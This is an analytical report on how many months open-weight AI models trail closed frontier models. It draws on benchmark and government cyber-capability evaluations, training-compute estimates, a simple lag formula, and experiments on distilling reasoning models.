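The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ruled out hosting faults in one case. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. It then compared the model with GPT-5.5 and others.

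| Test | What it covers | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Public | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on browser software | Public | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real bugs | Public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
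| FrontierScience | Olympiad science | Public | 74.5% | 79.0% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |

The two software engineering tests appear to strongly support the idea that developers train towards public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is close to GPT-5.5 at fixing bugs from a well-known public collection but far behind on programs it cannot have seen. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the earlier Opus 4.6.

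But GLM-5.2 is also far behind on two public hacking tests, where training towards the benchmark should have helped. Like PortBench, these tests are hard. When every model scores over 90%, as on GPQA, their scores can't differ much. So the lag may be longer on private tests partly because they are newer and harder. The reason may not matter much to someone using the models, since real work is also often unfamiliar and hard.

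### Tests of hacking skill

Governments have measured the lag most carefully in hacking, where it affects how long defenders have to prepare. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, allowing five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

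AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking. At list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

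These results give AISI's range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The drop is better evidence than most of the trends above, because one organisation ran its own tests on both sets of models. AISI did not use special prompting or tools to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. The longer figure is also based on only a few cyber ranges, and AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

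In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat these gains. The first test of this was Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI examined together in July, shortly before its weights were due to be released.

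*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and the most capable closed models on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, the last of which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Counting partial credit, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

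Kimi K3 looked better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times in ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it a way in. Real networks would be harder, since the test network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack.

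Open models can score far below closed models on a given date and still be only a short time behind. When closed models improve suddenly, the gap in scores widens immediately. The lag in months grows only if open models then take longer than before to reach those scores, and that only becomes clear later.

Results from the autumn suggest that open models did not take much longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 16 October) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on a version of the ECI for hacking, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also reported that month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. These were complete attacks on a current browser by a model anyone could download, but they do not show how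 GLM-5.3 would have done on the tasks that defeated Kimi K3, because those tasks involved Chrome, which runs different software.

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of four to five months. AISI treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier of June 2026, so Moonshot appears to have matched the spring's large advance in closed models in about the usual time. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, while openly available models have become more skilled.

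According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights and said that this had reduced the model's hacking skills. The lag in hacking skills therefore depends partly on what followers choose to release, and a less cautious company with the same abilities might have been closer behind.

### One model with several lags

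Many groups tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, so the differences below come entirely from the tests and from how each group defines a match.

| Source | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
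| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agentic tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The estimated lag is shortest when based on the developer's claim and longest when based on the longest task. CAISI's combined figures use a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, and it gives hard tasks some influence on the results even when most models have nearly perfect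 scores on the easy ones.

Unfamiliar tasks that involve images may be another weak point. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

All of these lags would be longer if counted from the end of training instead of from public release. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the two at 218 days for GPT-4. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it released Fable 5 114 days later. Adding about 114 days to the 2026 lags would roughly double many of them. But the lag behind GPT-4 would grow by even more, so private development does not explain why catch-up times have been shorter since then.

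### Whether the lag is growing

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, on release day | 4.3 months (R1, January 2025) | 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Shrinking |
| SemiAnalysis, first closed model of each era | 8.5 months (o1) | 4.8 months (Opus 4.5) or 6 months (GPT-5.2) | Shrinking |
| Epoch's general index | 3.5 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Little change |
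| AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Shrank, then held |
| Nine public benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months (first half of 2026) | Growing |
| Eight private benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months (first half of 2026) | Growing |

Some of the disagreement comes from where each trend starts, and neither December 2024 nor January 2025 is a fair baseline by itself. DeepSeek released V3 in late December and R1 less than four weeks later. The Artificial Analysis scores that yaroslavvb used show the widest gap on record at V3, so almost any later model looks like progress. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap is narrowest at R1, which makes almost any later model look like a setback.

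Both trends that show the lag growing end before the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did well on nearly every measure that includes them. On public tests of general ability, the lag in late 2026 was therefore probably no longer than R1's four months, and it may have been closer to two months on the day of a strong release. For hacking, the lag was fairly steady at four to seven months.

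The private benchmarks are harder to judge. CAISI's PortBench result shows that GLM-5.2 still had a serious weakness on unfamiliar software tasks in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro's good results on AISI's new ranges suggest that Moonshot had partly caught up on unfamiliar tasks by November, at least in hacking. A lag of six to ten months on unfamiliar work fits most of this evidence. Testing the newest open-weight models on the same eight private benchmarks would show whether the lag has kept growing since the spring.

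## Records of training compute and cost

In the case histories, reproduction took longest when it needed an expensive new pretraining run. If frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, followers with less money and fewer chips should fall further behind. Records of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) only partly support this prediction. Followers have matched models that probably took about ten times as much compute as their own, and did so faster than a gap of that size would suggest.

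### What leaders and followers have used

Outsiders can estimate training compute fairly well for open-weight models, whose size is public. Training takes roughly six operations for every weight the model uses on every token it reads. DeepSeek's base model for R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

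$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. OpenAI has not published the size of o1 or of its training data, and Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is speculative: 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times R1's total. For that estimate, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training.

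Epoch AI also publishes estimates for many other models. The table gives some of them in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, with Epoch's confidence labels and each model's score on the ECI, Epoch's index of general capability.

| Model | Released | Access | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | Likely | 142.0 |
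| Updated R1 | May 2025 | Open weights | 4.0 | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open weights | 4.2 | Likely | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open weights | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open weights | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

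The training compute of the leading open-weight models hardly grew during 2025. Kimi K2.5 used less than 1.5 times as much as R1 had a year earlier. GPT-5's estimated training compute is about 11 times that of Kimi K2.5, a gap similar to the one between o1 and R1, although the figures for both closed models are speculative.

More training compute did not reliably produce a better model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points above the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. xAI's Grok 4 apparently took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. DeepSeek's updated R1 reached almost the same score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later, with about an eighth of the compute.

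Estimates of training compute are scarcer for 2026. Epoch AI's table has no compute figure for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so this comparison ends before DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $5.6 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million. Most of R1's cost came from training its base model. The RL and other training that turned the base model into R1 took 512 chips less than twelve days, which would cost under $300,000 at the same price.

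### Experiments and chips

These sums cover only the final training run. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, such as testing whether a new method still works at a larger scale. A follower that could copy a finished training recipe would need much less compute for experiments, but Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

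The gap in total spending may therefore matter more than the gap between final training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Chinese developers also have fewer chips, partly because of American export controls. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips Huawei makes have roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power of those Nvidia makes. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's site has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

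A site that size could still train a very large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity as equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, provided they did nothing else. In practice the site probably has many users. So a shortage of chips is more likely to limit how many experiments a Chinese developer can do before a large run, and how many customers it can serve afterwards, than to prevent the run itself.

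Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that China can access the equivalent of 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may be too high, because the United States moved to cut off smuggled and rented chips in November 2026, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

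### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave a figure for its training compute, which leading developers rarely do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some models took far less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

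The ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is only 17 times the compute Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Most of 2026's Claude models therefore used at most about 17 times as much compute as a follower's run at the start of that year, and any growth in Moonshot's runs since then would have narrowed the gap.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commentator Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more compute. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. If these figures are right, the largest runs are still growing quickly, and a lab repeating Fable 5's run would need about 50 times Kimi K2.5's compute.

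McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, a follower without Anthropic's methods would need more compute to make the same model, so even a small training run can be hard to reproduce if it depends on secret methods.

Some of the efficiency came from post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies made these gains without better pretraining, and a follower that has a good base model may be able to repeat them cheaply, as DeepSeek did with o1.

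Pretraining still matters, though. METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Followers will need more chips to keep up if larger runs caused this, but if the cause was better data and methods, they will need to discover or copy those.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability gained per unit of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the capability of a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ FLOP in a year and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in two.

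Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress using only public methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

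Their figure might be too low for a real follower. They left out post-training, which has produced some of the largest recent gains, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 400,000 times less than R1. Many improvements become worthwhile only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% on a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, a small experiment will miss most of their value, and a developer with large runs will benefit more than one with small runs.

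On the other hand, the sixfold figure may be too high for a follower, because it includes improvements that leaders have kept secret. A follower's rate depends on how much it can discover itself, copy, or learn from leaders' models.

### The price of running a model

The price of running a model of a given ability, as distinct from the cost of training one, is also falling quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell by about 70% a year. The fall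 came from new, cheaper models, since developers seldom cut the price of an existing one.

A follower can't infer the cost of making a model from a drop in its price per answer. A seller can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit or by replacing a large model with a small one trained on the large one's outputs, and in either case somebody had to pay for the large model.

The cost of running a model affects followers indirectly, because RL requires the model to generate huge numbers of attempts. Generating them may be getting more expensive at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer, and they suggest that the cost of post-training may follow the same trend.

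### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows how a compute gap turns into a delay. Suppose a leader trains a model with $G$ times as much compute as a follower can afford on the same date. The follower's training compute then grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and each unit of it becomes $a$ times as effective. After $t$ years, the follower can do the equivalent of a run $(a \times g)^t$ times as large as its original one. It matches the leader's old model when this equals $G$, so

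$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln(a \times g)}.$$

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower that triples its compute every year would close a tenfold gap in $t = \ln 10 / \ln 18 = 0.80$ years, or 9.6 months.

| Case | $G$ | $a$ | $g$ | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's compute stays the same | 10 | 6 | 1 | 15.4 |
| It grows as from R1 to Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 6 | 1.45 | 12.8 |
| It triples each year | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9.6 |
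| It triples, but secrecy halves the efficiency gain | 10 | 3 | 3 | 12.6 |
| It triples, but efficiency grows only as fast as Patel and Han found | 10 | 1.9 | 3 | 15.9 |
| It triples, but the leader starts further ahead | 30 | 6 | 3 | 14.1 |

The lag is not very sensitive to the compute gap. Widening the gap from tenfold to 30-fold adds four and a half months to the original lag of 9.6 months, and a 100-fold gap doubles it. Secrecy might halve the efficiency gain, which would add three months.

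The cost of the leader's run enters the formula only through $G$, the run's size relative to the follower's. If the leader and the follower both triple their training compute every year, the cost of a frontier model rises but the lag stays at 9.6 months. If the leader's compute instead grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, $G$ rises from 10 to 17 after a year and the lag lengthens to 11.7 months. Rising pretraining cost therefore slows followers only when they can't raise their own spending at the same rate. It could well have slowed open-weight developers in 2025, whose runs grew by less than half.

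### Why measured lags are shorter

The formula predicts delays of roughly 10 to 16 months for these cases, while benchmark studies give about two to four months on public tests of general ability in late 2026. With $a \times g = 18$, a four-month lag would mean the leader had only a 2.6-fold advantage, so followers have caught up as though the gap were much smaller than tenfold.

Private benchmarks fit the formula better. Their lags of eight to ten months correspond to a 7- to 11-fold compute gap, about the same as the estimated gaps between R1 and o1 and between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. This may be a coincidence, since the inputs are rough. But we would expect it if the formula describes general ability reasonably well and followers gain extra points on familiar tests by training for them.

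Part of the difference is that the formula counts from the leader's training run, not from its model's release. SemiAnalysis assumes that Anthropic's Mythos model stayed private for 114 days. If a leader waits that long to release its model and the follower releases its own as soon as training ends, a lag of 9.6 months by the formula is just under six months when counted from the leader's release.

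Followers can also borrow from leaders, which the formula doesn't count. Epoch AI judges that training on a stronger model's outputs probably makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. If the gap shrank to threefold, the lag would fall from 9.6 months to 4.6. New ideas that spread quickly can also shorten the lag. R1's reasoning training brought a large gain for about 6% of the cost of its base model, so DeepSeek caught up on several tests in 4.3 months. Steady progress at sixfold a year would have taken 15.4 months.

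Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to explain. It matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks after four to five months, but the formula would predict a lag of well over a year if Mythos 5 took several times 10²⁶ FLOP and Moonshot's runs were still close to the size of Kimi K2.5's. Moonshot may have scaled up its runs enormously, the leaders' runs may be smaller than Nesov supposes, or hacking skill may depend more on post-training than on total compute. An estimate of Kimi K3's training compute would help decide between these explanations.

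### What else the formula leaves out

Research compute is probably the most important omission. The formula treats efficiency gains as something that happens to every developer at the same rate, but developers find them by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

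A follower with equally good staff and a tenth of the research compute would make progress $10^{0.45} \approx 2.8$ times more slowly. If leaders' efficiency grows sixfold a year, this follower's would grow only 1.9-fold a year without copying. The measured lags are too short for such slow growth, which suggests that followers get most of their efficiency gains from others.

Leaders can also use their own models to speed up research, and they can run more of them. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this effect noticeable but modest and expected it to grow. This effect would give leaders a higher $a$ than followers even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

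Developers also train models in separate runs. A follower may have enough compute to match a model in June but not begin its next large run until August. If that run takes three months, the follower will match the model in November at the earliest. This makes real lags more uneven than the formula's. Some things a follower needs, including RL environments and the willingness to release weights, also have little to do with compute.

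### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training does not by itself remove a leader's advantage. As efficiency rises, more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), but every developer, including the leader, can also train a better model with its existing budget (the performance effect).

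Gains in training efficiency make existing capabilities available to more companies and also help the leader find new ones. Suppose a frontier run costs $120 million and efficiency rises sixfold in a year. A company with $20 million can then train last year's frontier model, while the company with $120 million can train a model that would have cost $720 million with last year's methods.

A leader can therefore stay ahead permanently even if others reproduce each of its results quickly. The largest investors tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others gain access later. Spending heavily on a particular model gives a leader little lasting protection, because the cost of reproducing that model keeps falling.

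### Why a gap can close on one measure and widen on another

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask what happens in the long run if leaders keep increasing their spending exponentially while other developers spend a fixed amount and benefit only from cheaper chips and better methods. The answer depends on the measure of performance. Let $P(C)$ be a model's performance when its effective compute is $C$. Let the leader's effective compute grow by a factor of $b$ a year and the follower's by a smaller factor, $a$, which here includes cheaper hardware. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the difference always disappears eventually:

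$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0 \quad \text{for all } b > a > 1.$$

Any other measure that rises smoothly with compute is "mighty". The paper proves that a measure with an upper limit is always meek. On a benchmark marked out of 100%, for example, both developers approach the maximum, so the gap between them has to close. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some conditions on how smoothly it grows.

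The same underlying progress can produce both results. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and a single mistake ruins it. The leader's error rate per step starts at 1% and the follower's at 2%. Later, the leader's rate falls to 0.01% and the follower's to 0.04%.

| Measure | Leader, early | Follower, early | Leader, later | Follower, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task | 90.4% | 81.7% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
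| Longest task with a 50% success rate | 69 steps | 34 steps | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps |

The gap on the ten-step task falls from nearly nine percentage points to 0.3, while the gap in task length grows from 35 steps to about 5,200. People who want help with a short task and check the result would soon have no reason to pay for the leader's model, but those who want a model to work alone for weeks would have more reason to pay for it than before.

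Chess shows the practical effect of a closed gap. The best chess programs keep improving with more computing power, but a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. Extra strength beyond that point is worthless for beating humans. It still matters in a match between two programs, and Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover contests where only relative ranking counts.

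Their theorems concern the very long run. On a benchmark with an upper limit, the gap usually widens before it narrows, and this may take many years. The framework also assumes that everyone shares improvements in methods and hardware. If leaders keep some to themselves, convergence takes longer but still happens as long as shared progress continues.

The gap in scores can shrink even while the lag grows. Suppose that every year the leader triples its compute, the follower's compute stays fixed, and both become six times as efficient. By the lag formula, each new frontier model takes the follower 7.4 months longer to match than the one released a year before. Their scores on an old benchmark will still converge, because both will eventually get nearly every question right.

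The reverse can happen on a measure with no upper limit. Suppose the 4.4-month lag in Mozilla's fit to METR's data never changed, and the task length of closed models kept doubling every 5.5 months. When the best closed model could do ten-hour tasks, the best open-weight model could do tasks of just under six hours. Eleven months later, the figures would be 40 hours and 23. The lag would be the same, but the gap in task length would have grown from about four hours to 17.

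## Experiments on training from a stronger model's outputs

Developers behind the frontier have caught up faster than their training compute would predict, and distillation is one likely reason. In experiments, distillation transfers much of a strong model's skill at a particular kind of task with little compute, but it transfers less of the model's ability across many tasks. Hiding the strong model's reasoning traces makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

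### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Distilling a reasoning model usually takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning traces if it shows them.
3. Filter the results, for example by removing wrong answers.
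4. Train the student to predict the teacher's responses one token at a time.

The last step works like pretraining on a much smaller body of text. For a prompt $q$ and a response of $T$ tokens, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, $y_t$. A token that the student considered 90% likely adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. The student therefore learns most where the teacher wrote something it did not expect.

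RL, in which the student learns from its own attempts, gives far less guidance per token than training on a stronger model's outputs, since an attempt thousands of tokens long may receive a single score. But RL needs no teacher and can reinforce methods that no existing model uses.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which parts of distillation matter. For each variation, they produced 31,600 examples, trained the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Training on the best source of programming questions gave an average score of 27.5% on coding tests, compared with 7.0% for one of the worst. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question also helped, since it multiplied the data without requiring new questions.

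None of the many methods they tried for filtering out bad answers improved the student significantly, so a follower can probably use questions whose answers it can't check. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than R1, even though it scored lower on the same tests. So a follower doesn't always need the strongest model available as a teacher, and an open-weight one may be enough.

### What R1's students learned

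In the best-known distillation experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller models without any RL, using the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The table gives the results that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the four Qwen students. For comparison, it also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. MATH is a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
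|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 (teacher), 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME with a twentieth of the weights. With RL alone, the same base model reached only 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, even after more than 10,000 steps. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than RL and took less compute.

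The gains can be uneven: the smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse on graduate-level science and programming. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, it scored less than nine percentage points above random guessing. Competition mathematics mostly requires a small number of facts and a careful method, which a student can learn from worked examples. Science questions also require a lot of specialised knowledge, which a small model has less capacity to store.

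### How many examples it takes

Some groups have used only about a thousand carefully chosen examples. Guha and colleagues compared two such datasets, s1 and LIMO, with their own data, using the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Their own data gave better results in mathematics, programming and science. Their project's successive releases also suggest that more data helps:

| Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
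|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| 1 million | 60.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.7% |

These figures overstate the effect of adding more examples, because the project also improved its questions and changed the teacher model for the last release. Going from 1 million to 1.2 million examples could hardly have added eight points on AIME by itself.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui et al., 2025) gives a cleaner comparison. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics was trained on the 17,000-example and 114,000-example datasets. Its score on AIME was 32.7% with the smaller dataset and 46.7% with the larger one, but its score on GPQA rose only from 43.2% to 45.2%. The starting model also mattered, as a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size reached only 21.0% on AIME with the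 17,000 examples. Distillation seems to work best when the student model already has most of what it needs from pretraining.

Even the larger datasets are small compared with those used for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, roughly 1/3,700 of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model.

### Why the savings shrink across many tests

Epoch AI used models distilled from R1 to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation can replace. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their scores on MATH. A lab that used distillation to catch up and measured its progress only on MATH would greatly overestimate how far it had caught up.

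Across a wider range of tests, the evidence suggests that distillation reduces the resources needed by several times. Ai2's Olmo 3 needed only a sixth as much text as comparable open models, but its training combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models offer another rough guide, since they probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tests that require recalling many facts.

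Distillation can also fail to improve some abilities. Guha and colleagues' best model scored 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while a comparison model with no reasoning training scored 12.7%. The 1.2 million training examples covered mathematics, programming and science but did not add the specialist knowledge that the exam requires.

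Distilling a broad range of skills therefore takes prompts on many subjects and a student large enough to learn from all of them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same breadth. Chinese developers' largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, so size limits them less than it limits the students in most of these experiments.

### Hidden and summarised traces

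OpenAI, Google and Anthropic limit what users see of their models' reasoning, often by showing a short summary instead of the full trace. In mathematics, this hides most of the material useful for training, since the final answer may be a single number. An agent working on a long task reveals more, because users can see which commands it ran and in what order.

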